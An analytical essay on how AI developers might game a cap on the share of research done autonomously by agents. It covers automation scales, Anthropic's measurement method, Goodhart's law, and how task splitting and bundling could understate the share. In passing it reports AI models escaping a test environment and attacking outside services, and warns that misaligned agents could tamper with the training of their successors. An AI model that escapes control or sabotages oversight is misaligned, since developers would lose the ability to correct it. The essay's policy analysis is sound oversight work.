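# How AI developers could game a cap on the share of research done autonomously by AI

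## What would a cap on autonomous AI research limit, and how would the share be calculated?

A cap on autonomous AI research would limit, by law or agreement, the share of a developer's AI research that AI agents do with little human involvement. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, such as writing code, running it, reading the results and choosing what to try next. "Developers" here means the frontier companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As of December 2026, no known law, agreement or formal proposal contains such a cap. In September 2026, however, Anthropic published a method for measuring the share. Many people inside and outside the companies also want some way to limit automated research.

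### What AI research consists of, and what agents do in it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four stages. Researchers think of ideas and choose among them. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, watching the large ones for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. Both training runs, in which a model learns from data on large clusters of chips, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely, go through these stages. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a finer breakdown, listing over sixty tasks in six categories. Its category for running things includes monitoring training runs, keeping hardware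 clusters healthy and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable.

Definitions of AI research differ in what they include. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research. A developer that had automated its safety work more than its other research would report a higher share under Chan and colleagues' definition.

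Agents already do most of the coding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

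Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research proper. The agents' record in research is harder to judge. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses the term "research taste" for the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying, and finds signs of fast improvement there but less clear evidence than for software engineering. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers working for a similar time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%.

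### Why some people want a limit

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a signed letter to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. IFP reads the letter as resting on three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace it is a good response.

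One worry is that AI systems could build better AI systems, which then build better ones still, so quickly that dangerous capabilities (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons) arrive before anyone has built defences against them. The other is that the research will get too little oversight. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need, because agents produce more code and experiments than people can check. It can also make oversight less effective, because researchers who no longer do the work by hand lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

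Pistillo and colleagues add that a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with the training or testing of its successor and so pass the misalignment on to a more capable model. People would have few chances to notice. By Anthropic's figures, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Agents have already escaped human control on a limited scale. IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services.

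A cap would help oversight fairly directly, because it would keep people closely involved in a fixed part of the work. To estimate its effect on speed, suppose that research tasks run one after another and that each takes the same time. If agents finished their permitted 20% instantly, the other 80% would still take 80% of the original time, so research could go at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. But the people doing that 80% also have AI help, which a cap on autonomous work does not limit. If that help made them three times as fast, the ceiling would rise to 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 times the original speed.

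Not everyone agrees that automated AI research is a problem. Some observers CSET describes see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could also narrow the oversight gap, since agents leave extensive logs, developers can monitor them continuously, and researchers freed from routine work could spend the time on checking. Slower AI research also has downsides, such as later medical treatments and less economic growth, which IFP thinks policymakers should take seriously.

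The evidence on acceleration is mixed too. According to IFP, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models above the earlier trend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later had unusually broad access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment found that internal AI systems are likely helping Anthropic to improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR reports that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to interpret it.

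### Whether anyone has proposed a share cap

None of the policy proposals from this debate sets a maximum share. IFP makes 23 recommendations, on matters such as transparency, verification technology, chip controls and talks with China. Its version of pacing is to identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage developers to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. Pistillo and colleagues want a minimum standard of transparency, under which companies would report to the government how much of their research they have handed to agents.

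Chan and colleagues come closest, listing "whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement in AI R&D" among the decisions policymakers may face, though they don't answer the question. Depending on how a law defined involvement, a required human share of 80% could amount to a 20% cap on the autonomous share. Other limits, such as ceilings on computing power or waiting periods before a developer uses a new model for research, would not be based on a share.

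Any account of how developers would behave under a share cap is therefore an inference from developers' published automation figures, studies of how people review work, and how firms in other industries have responded to comparable limits.

### The formula and the automation levels

The calculation itself is one division:

autonomous share = autonomous work / all counted work

A cap can't be applied until its rules specify which work counts, how much weight each piece of work gets, and how little human involvement makes a piece of work autonomous. The last of these requires a scale. Epoch AI's list rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it, and Anthropic adopted the scale for its own measurements. The levels are usually called AL0 to AL5.

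| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing of use | All of the work |
| AL1 (marginal) | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing a write-up | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the task and review everything |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces together |
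| AL4 (leads) | Most of the task from start to finish, given a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Work at AL4 is "AI-led" in what follows, and work at AL3 or below is "assisted".

Watching a training run shows how the levels differ. At AL2, an agent might plot the run's error rate for a researcher to read. At AL3, the researcher would ask the agent to investigate a sudden spike, then choose which suspected cause to pursue and tell the agent what repair to write. At AL4, the researcher would ask the agent to keep the run healthy overnight and would approve its repairs. At AL5, the agent would do all this with nobody asking or approving. The steps from AL2 to AL4 are gradual, and two honest observers could easily disagree about which level they were seeing. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite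 subjective".

### How Anthropic measured its share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects their release to a call days earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic wanted other developers to be able to take the same measurements.

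The first measurement is an index of research automation. The fullest press account of the method is IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work". Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks in model research and development from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped the tasks into a tree with 542 nodes at different levels of detail. The 378 most detailed categories average about 40 sampled tasks each. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

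Anthropic's own models both gathered the evidence and graded it. Using models makes it practical to rate thousands of tasks, and a separate evaluator is better than letting one model grade its own findings. But this is still not an outside measurement. A systematic error in how Claude reads Slack threads could affect the whole index, for instance if it tends to overlook the conversation in which a researcher changed the plan.

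For August 2026, the index put none of the measured work at AL5. Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues also quote from Anthropic. Whether Anthropic would have complied with a cap of, say, 20% depends entirely on where the rule drew the line:

| Work that counts as autonomous | Anthropic's share, August 2026 | Under a 20% cap |
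|---|---|---|
| AL5 only | 0% | Complies |
| AL4 and above | About 26% | Exceeds the cap |
| AL3 and above | Over 90% | Exceeds the cap |

A line at AL5 would restrict nothing that Anthropic was doing, and a line at AL3 would prohibit most of its research as currently done, including a great deal that people direct closely. AL4 is therefore the natural choice, but most of the research would fall just below that line. If over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then more than 64% is at AL3. For that work, compliance would depend on the difference between "close human direction" and supervision of "a high-level ask".

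The autonomous share also depends on how work is weighted. Suppose there are two categories of work, one with 5 tasks, all AI-led, and one with 75 tasks, all assisted. The autonomous share is 50% if each category counts equally, but about 6% (5/80) if each task does. Counting hours would give yet another result. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by 6 to 1, which would put the agents' share of all hours at 6/7, or about 86%. That figure covers the whole company and includes agents under close direction, so it doesn't measure autonomous research, but it suggests how far a share could move if a rule counted hours instead of tasks.

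Weighting research by tasks or hours would not capture its importance either. Drawing a chart and deciding to start a costly training run can each count as one task. Pistillo and colleagues regard handing such decisions to agents as a step change in risk, but doing so would barely change the measured share if all tasks counted equally.

Anthropic published these numbers when no legal limit depended on them, and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated on a slowdown. A cap would attach a penalty to the measurement, so Goodhart's law would apply. This is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people use it as a target.

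### Why the figures from OpenAI and Google do not compare

Other developers have published numbers that look like autonomous shares. For example, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours on their own. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) aims to measure both how agents speed up research and where their performance remains uneven.

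The 46% is a success rate, calculated only over tasks of a certain length that researchers gave to agents, whereas an autonomous share is calculated over all the counted research. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 such tasks and gives 100 of them to agents, which complete 46 unaided. The success rate is 46% and the autonomous share is 4.6%. If the laboratory instead gives agents 800 tasks and they complete 368 unaided, the success rate is still 46%, but the share rises to 36.8%.

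Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of the new code at Google. This figure measures only code, so it leaves out ideas, experiments and the analysis of results. It also doesn't show how closely a person directed the writing. An agent that follows a researcher's detailed instructions is working at AL3 at most, yet its lines count towards the 50% just as those of an agent working alone would. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the merged code but led only about 26% of the research.

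So we cannot use the 26%, the 46% and the 50% to rank the three companies. Google could be more automated than Anthropic, or much less. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own metrics. Chan and colleagues doubt that any single metric would be enough, and recommend tracking several together, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of labour. A cap, however, would need one number, calculated in the same way for every company.

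### A firm with a hundred tasks

Suppose, for simplicity, that a firm does 100 research tasks in a year, all of equal size and importance. Thirty are AI-led and seventy are assisted. The law counts work at AL4 or above as autonomous and caps the autonomous share at 20%. The firm's share is 30 / 100 = 30%, so it is ten tasks over the limit.

The firm can comply by putting people back in close charge of ten AI-led tasks, which brings the share to 20 / 100 = 20%. It could instead drop AI-led tasks altogether, but it would have to drop thirteen, because each dropped task also shrinks the total. Dropping twelve leaves 18 / 88, or 20.5%, and dropping thirteen leaves 17 / 87, or 19.5%. Both methods reduce the firm's reliance on autonomous agents. Gaming, whether by lawful means or by false reporting, would bring the reported share down to 20% without changing that reliance.

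## Why would a cap on a share invite gaming?

The firm with a hundred tasks could comply honestly by having people closely direct ten of them again. That would slow its research, and the slowdown would grow as agents got faster. No developer has yet faced such a cap, so what follows is an inference.

### What exceeding the cap would be worth

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on computers that divide a calculation among several processors. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow come to take up most of the time. This is now known as Amdahl's law, and it applies to research as well:

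time needed = people's share of the work + (agents' share of the work / agents' speed)

Suppose a project would take a firm's researchers 100 days, and agents take over 20 days' worth of that work. If the agents are ten times as fast as people, they finish their part in 2 days and the project takes 82. Making them a hundred times as fast would only bring the total down to 80.2 days. But if the firm gave the original agents 40 days' worth of work, the project would take 64 days. So under a 20% cap, making agents faster soon saves little additional time, and the firm can gain much more by handing over more of the work.

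Each further increase in agent work also shortens the project by a larger percentage, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Going from 20 to 30 days' worth of agent work shortens it by 11%, from 82 days to 73, while going from 80 to 90 shortens it by 32%, from 28 days to 19. The same report also describes a competitive incentive. Anthropic expects that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead, so a developer that complied while a rival gamed the cap might never catch up.

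Some evidence suggests that people are already the slow part. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary whose title means "Employment changes inside Anthropic", specifies that this figure is for interactive sessions, which employees start themselves. Without the waiting, such a session would take a fifth of the time. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

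Anthropic's research would not necessarily go five times as fast without people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Little is lost when an agent sits idle if the researcher is meanwhile working with another one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although agents were automating some components. Amdahl's law would predict this for a company where people still do many of the steps. The immediate gain from exceeding a cap may therefore be modest at some developers, but it would grow as the human steps became a larger part of the total time.

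### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original wording, which says that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, dates from 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes it to Strathern and illustrates it with a story from Hanoi under French rule. The authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

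Research records are now decent evidence of who made the decisions, because nobody gains by faking them. If a Slack thread shows a researcher choosing between two experiments, the researcher probably did choose. A cap would give developers a reason to stage such threads, which would make the records less reliable for an index like Anthropic's that depends on them.

### Four ways the measure could fail

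Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. In each, someone pursues a goal through a proxy, and pressure on the proxy breaks its relationship with the goal. With a cap, the goal is to limit a developer's actual reliance on autonomous agents, and the proxy is the reported share.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires no dishonesty. The proxy equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who selects for good readings also selects for favorable errors. A developer might have ten teams, each with a true share of 25%. By chance, the graders put five teams at 20% and five at 30%. If the developer moves all its research to the five teams with low readings, it reports 20%, though its true share is still 25%. Having the same records graded several times and reporting the lowest result would have the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact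 measure, so a share cap would always be exposed to it.

In the *extremal* variant, the relationship holds over the range where people observed it but breaks down outside that range. Counting tasks gives a reasonable estimate of the amount of research while tasks are of ordinary size, but it would not if a developer split its assisted work into thousands of two-minute tasks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about intelligent agents, says this variant is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

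*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes what produces the measure. A teacher who raises pupils' grades changes the measure of learning without teaching them anything more. If a rule treated a logged human decision as proof of close direction, a firm could easily log decisions by relabelling work or approving it in batches. The regulator could also cause the failure. Suppose researchers who sign off on a task today have usually checked it carefully. If the law required a signature on every task, signing would become routine and a signature would no longer indicate much care.

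In the *adversarial* variant, someone's goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The authorities had assumed that the reward wouldn't affect the supply of cobras, but breeding increased it. A share cap would similarly rest on the assumption that a developer's research happens inside the developer, which would no longer hold if the developer moved the work to an affiliate.

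| Form of gaming | Main variant | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the most favourable of several measurements | Regressional | The reported figure includes a lucky error |
| Splitting or bundling tasks | Extremal | The number of tasks no longer reflects the amount of work |
| Relabelling work or approving it in batches | Causal | Records of human direction no longer come from human direction |
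| Moving work to affiliates or contractors | Adversarial | The developer's total leaves out part of its research |
| False reporting | Adversarial | The reported figure no longer comes from the measurement |

These categories overlap, since a firm that games a cap on purpose is always an adversary of the regulator, whichever mechanism it uses. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair, but the distinction is still useful for choosing remedies. For example, averaging several measurements would reduce random error but would do nothing about work that a firm had moved to another company.

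Gaming could make a cap useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. A cap would show the weak form if the reported share fell and nothing else changed. It would show the strong form if, say, research moved to an affiliate with worse monitoring, leaving less oversight than without a cap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The strong form is more likely when very large gaps are rare but possible (a "long-tailed" distribution). This suggests regulators should worry less about small grading disputes than about the few manoeuvres that could hide an entire research programme.

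### A small model of the incentive

A simple model can show how far a firm would go. Call the cap *k* and let *m* be the amount of manipulation, meaning the gap between the true share and the reported share. The firm reports exactly *k*, so its true share is *k + m*. Each unit of true share is worth *v* to the firm. Manipulation costs (*g*/2)*m*², which means that the first few relabelled tasks cost almost nothing and later ones cost more and more, as the plausible cases run out. The firm therefore chooses *m* to maximise:

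payoff = v(k + m) − (g/2)m²

The marginal benefit of manipulation is *v* and its marginal cost is *gm*, so the firm manipulates until the two are equal, at *m = v/g*. With *v* = 10, *g* = 50 and a cap of 20%, *m* is 10/50 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The firm reports 20% while its true share is 40%. Its payoff is 4 − 1 = 3, compared with 2 if it complied honestly.

An expected penalty of 6 per unit of manipulation (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) would reduce the net gain per unit to 4, so *m* = 4/50 = 0.08 and the true share is 28%. The firm would comply fully only if the expected penalty were at least *v*, which is 10.

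| Value of autonomy (v) | Expected penalty | Manipulation | True share under a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 points | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 8 points | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | None | 20% |
| 15 | 0 | 30 points | 50% |
| 15 | 6 | 18 points | 38% |

The last two rows show what could happen as agents improve. If *v* rises from 10 to 15 and the penalty stays at 6, the true share climbs from 28% to 38% under the same law. A fine that worked well when the cap took effect could be too small a few years later.

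In the model, a cap can work even when firms game it. The amount of manipulation doesn't depend on *k*, so lowering the cap from 20% to 10% also lowers the true share by ten points, for instance from 40% to 30%.

All these results depend on the model's assumptions, several of which are doubtful. The model gives every unit of autonomy the same value. By Amdahl's law later units should be worth more, which would encourage more manipulation. But a firm may run out of work that it wants agents to lead. The firm with a hundred tasks wants agents to lead only thirty of them, so without a penalty it would manipulate by ten points and stay at 30%, as if there were no cap. With the penalty of 6, it would go down to 28%.

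The cost curve is questionable too. The model treats the first bit of manipulation as almost free, which implies that every firm would game at least slightly unless there were a penalty. Real firms face costs as soon as they start, such as legal advice, damage to their reputation if exposed, and employees who refuse to take part. In the example, gaming without a penalty gains the firm 1, so a starting cost of 1.5 would deter it. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter on pacing automated research, and some of them might well report a scheme to evade a cap. But the cost of gaming could also fall over time, because a firm that builds software for relabelling tasks can reuse it every year.

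The model also assumes that the firm knows exactly what share an auditor will find and that penalties grow in proportion to the manipulation. If audits were noisy, a cautious firm might aim for 18% to leave a margin. If the penalty for any serious breach were instead a shutdown of the developer's research, the firm might stop just short of whatever counted as serious. The numbers in the table only illustrate how the incentives interact, and nobody has measured *v* or *g* for a real developer.

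### Avoidance, false reporting and drift

A reported share can be too low for three reasons, which call for different responses. If an agent fixes problems in a training run overnight and a researcher approves the fixes in the morning, the work is AI-led and should count towards the cap.

In lawful avoidance, the firm rearranges the work to fit the wording of the rule. If a task counts as assisted whenever a person makes a decision halfway through, the firm can have the agent pause so that somebody can choose between two nearly identical repairs. The person did make that decision, so the report is accurate. In false reporting, the firm knowingly records that a researcher chose the repair when the researcher was asleep.

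Work can drift from AI-assisted to AI-led without anyone planning it. Suppose that in January a researcher reads the agent's diagnosis, compares the possible causes and tells the agent which repair to write. By June the agent has been right so often that the researcher accepts its first suggestion within seconds. The work is now AI-led but is still listed as "assisted" on the form, though nobody has lied.

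The volume of agent work makes drift likely. Hochstein reports that a person reading 250 words a minute, the speed Anthropic's study assumed, would need 424 hours to read the output of one week of agent use in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, agents in Anthropic's research organisation had 19 times as many interactive hours as employees. Pistillo and colleagues argue that reviewers facing such volumes must either rubber-stamp the work or hand the review to other agents. They also quote Anthropic's admission, in the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

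A penalty for misreporting would deter false reports but not lawful avoidance, which regulators would have to address by changing the rule's wording. Suppose avoidance and false reporting each have the cost curve from the model, and the penalty of 6 applies only to false reports. The firm would then use 20 points of avoidance and 8 points of false reporting, for a true share of 48%. Neither remedy works very well against drift, because nobody is deciding whether it is worthwhile, and the firm itself may not know that it is happening. But a firm that noticed the drift and kept filing the same forms would be moving towards false reporting.

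### How a cap would reverse today's incentive

No cap was in force when Anthropic published its estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research. Anthropic says it wanted to give the public, third parties and governments a better view of what happens inside developers. But Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) remarked of an earlier Anthropic study that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. A high automation figure could help it do that.

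So when a task could reasonably have been graded either AL3 or AL4, Anthropic had little commercial reason to prefer AL3, though this doesn't show that the 26% is inflated. Under a 20% cap, it would have a strong reason to prefer AL3. Moving six tasks in every hundred from AL4 to AL3 would lower the share from 26% to 20%, and with more than 64% of the work already at AL3, six more borderline cases might not stand out. If the share fell after a cap took effect, a regulator looking only at the figure couldn't tell whether people had taken back some of the work or the graders had become stricter about what counted as AI-led.

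## How could splitting or bundling tasks lower the reported share?

A developer could also lower its reported share without changing any task's grade. If the rule counts tasks, the share depends on where one task ends and the next begins, which the developer usually decides.

A firm with 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted tasks has an AI-led share of 30%, but it could meet a 20% cap without changing which work agents lead. If it splits each assisted task in two, it reports 30 / 170, or 17.6%. If it instead bundles the AI-led tasks in threes, it reports 10 / 80, or 12.5%. It could also add 50 trivial tasks for people, such as relabelling the axes of a chart, which would bring the share to 30 / 150, or exactly 20%.

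| What the firm does | AI-led tasks counted | Assisted tasks counted | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Splits every assisted task in two | 30 | 140 | 17.6% |
| Bundles AI-led tasks in threes | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Adds 50 trivial human tasks | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Splits and bundles together | 10 | 140 | 6.7% |

The firm doesn't need to go as far as most of these. If it bundles the 30 AI-led tasks into 17, the reported share is 17 / 87, or 19.5%, the same as if it had actually dropped thirteen of them.

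Splitting and bundling work in the same way. Suppose a firm has *A* AI-led tasks and *H* assisted ones. If it splits each assisted task into *s* pieces and bundles the AI-led tasks in groups of *b*, then:

reported share = A / (A + b × s × H)

Only the product of *b* and *s* matters, so bundling AI-led tasks in threes lowers the share as much as splitting each assisted task in three. To report 20%, the firm needs *b × s* to equal 4*A*/*H*. With 30 AI-led tasks and 70 assisted ones, that is 120/70, or about 1.7. The product would have to be 4 if agents led half the work, and 36 if they led 90%. A firm could therefore hide a moderate breach with little effort. To hide almost complete automation, its records would have to show a typical AI-led task as 36 times the size of an assisted one, and a regulator who read a few records would probably notice.

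### Why work records make this easy

Software teams record their work in units that have no fixed size. These include tickets (entries in a to-do list), commits (saved sets of code changes), and pull requests (proposed changes that somebody reviews before they join the main codebase). An engineer who repairs a data-loading program can open one ticket or five, and can submit the repair in one pull request or several. Many programmers prefer small pull requests because they are easier to review and undo. A manager who told staff to keep their changes small would be giving ordinary advice, and all the resulting records would be accurate.

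AI-led work tends to come in large units because it starts from a high-level request. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That project was in mathematics, but suppose a firm with 99 assisted tasks ran one AI research project of the same size. If the project counts as one task, the autonomous share is 1%. If each agent's part counts separately, the share is 10,000 / 10,099, or 99%.

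### How the share could fall by accident

The reported share can fall even if no one means to game the cap. A team that used to open ten tickets for a set of model evaluations, one for each test, might open only one when a researcher asks an agent to run the whole set. If agents take over 30 of a firm's 100 tasks in this way, those 30 tickets become three, and the firm reports a share of 3/73, or about 4%, instead of 30%.

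Automation can also create new work for people. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes on more of the research, people may shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If the firm with 30 AI-led tasks opened two tickets for people to check each of them, it would add 60 human tasks and its autonomous share would fall to 30 / 160, or 18.8%. If agents led all 100 original tasks and each had four checking tickets, the share would be 100 / 500, or 20%. Some of that checking might be valuable, and a cap should probably not discourage it, but the rule would have to specify whether checking counts as research.

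Splitting tasks can also raise the reported share. A firm could break the cap just because a software setting makes its agents submit their work in many small pull requests. Firms would then have a legitimate reason to reorganise their records, and a regulator would find it hard to distinguish that from bundling meant to evade the cap.

### Choosing where the allowance falls

Even a firm that counts its tasks honestly can choose where to use its allowance. Suppose it has ten lines of research, such as filtering training data and testing models for deception, with ten equal tasks in each. It could let agents lead two tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in two of the lines. The autonomous share is 20% in both cases.

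Only the second arrangement contains closed loops, which are lines of research where every task is AI-led or fully autonomous. In a closed loop, agents might take every step from choosing a question to interpreting the result, while people only supervise. If the firm spread the AI-led tasks out, researchers doing the other eight steps of each line would have more chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

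Closed loops are also faster. If each task takes a person one day and agents are ten times as fast, spreading out the AI-led tasks, two to a line, shortens every line from ten days to 8.2. Concentrating them in two lines shortens those to one day each and leaves the other eight at ten days. A firm might well prefer to concentrate them if one of the two lines could produce a better training method.

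A loop that kept running would soon use up the allowance unless the firm also bundled tasks. In ten days, each of the two closed loops could go through its ten steps ten times, for a total of 200 AI-led tasks, while people finished the 80 assisted tasks in the other lines. The true share would be 200 / 280, or 71%. If the firm logged each pass through the ten steps as one task, it would report 20 / 100, or 20%.

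Pistillo and colleagues warn that aggregate shares can conceal closed loops. People may still be slightly involved in most of a company's work while agents lead every task in one line of research. Anthropic has published only aggregate shares, so readers can't tell from its 26% for August 2026 whether any line of research is entirely AI-led. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies disclose automation levels for each category of task in a standard list, and flag every line of research in which all the tasks are AI-led. They note that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making reports of automation levels mandatory.

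Category figures would not be enough without the flag. A category is a kind of task, such as debugging or analysing results, and the same kinds occur in many lines of research. Suppose each of the ten lines consists of the same ten kinds of task. If two lines are closed loops, agents lead two of the ten tasks in every category, so the company reports a harmless-looking 20% for each. A company with no closed loops could report the same figures if agents led two tasks in each line, spread evenly across the categories.

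But a firm could avoid the flag fairly easily. It could have someone closely direct one minor task in an otherwise AI-led line, or merge a closed loop with an assisted line and call them one project. Reporting the share for each line would expose the first trick, since that line's share would be 90%. The merged project's share would be 50%, which might at least prompt questions. A rule could go further and limit the share in each line.

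### Evidence from other thresholds

The evidence on how people respond to such counting rules comes from other fields, where laws apply only to projects or contracts above a certain size. People avoid those laws by splitting the regulated work into pieces below the threshold. Under a share cap, a developer would instead split the assisted work and bundle the AI-led work. Both methods depend on being free to decide what counts as one item.

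In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, considered a directive that required assessments for projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland required them for peat extraction only from 50 hectares, for new forests only above 70 and for land reclamation only from 100. The European Commission objected that a developer could split a project into parts below the threshold. The court ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting these thresholds without making sure that splitting would not defeat the directive's purpose.

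For example, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites in the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland with many archaeological remains. The sites covered 256 hectares in total, or just over four hectares each, and none had required an assessment. The forestry rule partly guarded against splitting by adding together neighbouring areas that the same applicant had planted within three years. But several developers could still plant next to one another, each staying under 70 hectares.

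The case doesn't show that anybody split a project on purpose, and the Burren sites may have belonged to different farmers. Ireland complained that the Commission had not proved any abuse, but the CJEU replied that the Commission didn't have to, because the defect was in the wording of the law. The same reasoning would suit a share cap, whose drafters could close an obvious loophole before any developer had used it.

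Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) provides stronger evidence of deliberate behaviour. They studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let officials invite at least five firms of their choice to bid instead of holding an open auction if a contract's expected value was below a threshold. For construction, the threshold was 20 million crowns, or about $1 million. The data covered more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, so they could compare the distribution of contract values before and after the reform.

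After the reform, the number of contracts in the 250,000-crown-wide band just below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. Palguta and Pertold estimate that officials manipulated about 11% of the contracts awarded under the new procedure. Among manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a firm able to hide its owners tripled. They suggest that manipulation was less common for goods because their prices are easier to check. The size of a research task is at least as hard to check as the price of a service, so developers could probably manipulate a cap based on task counts in a similar way.

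These figures do not distinguish splitting from understating a contract's value. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to separate the two using about 120,000 Colombian contracts. In their example, a buyer facing a threshold of $7,112 could record a $7,250 purchase as $6,900, or divide it into two contracts of $4,000. Buyers mostly understated values around the lower of Colombia's two thresholds, while splitting seems to have been the main method around the higher one. In the researchers' model, this happens because each extra contract adds administrative costs, which make splitting unattractive for small purchases. Opening an extra ticket takes seconds, so a software developer would have little such reason to avoid splitting tasks.

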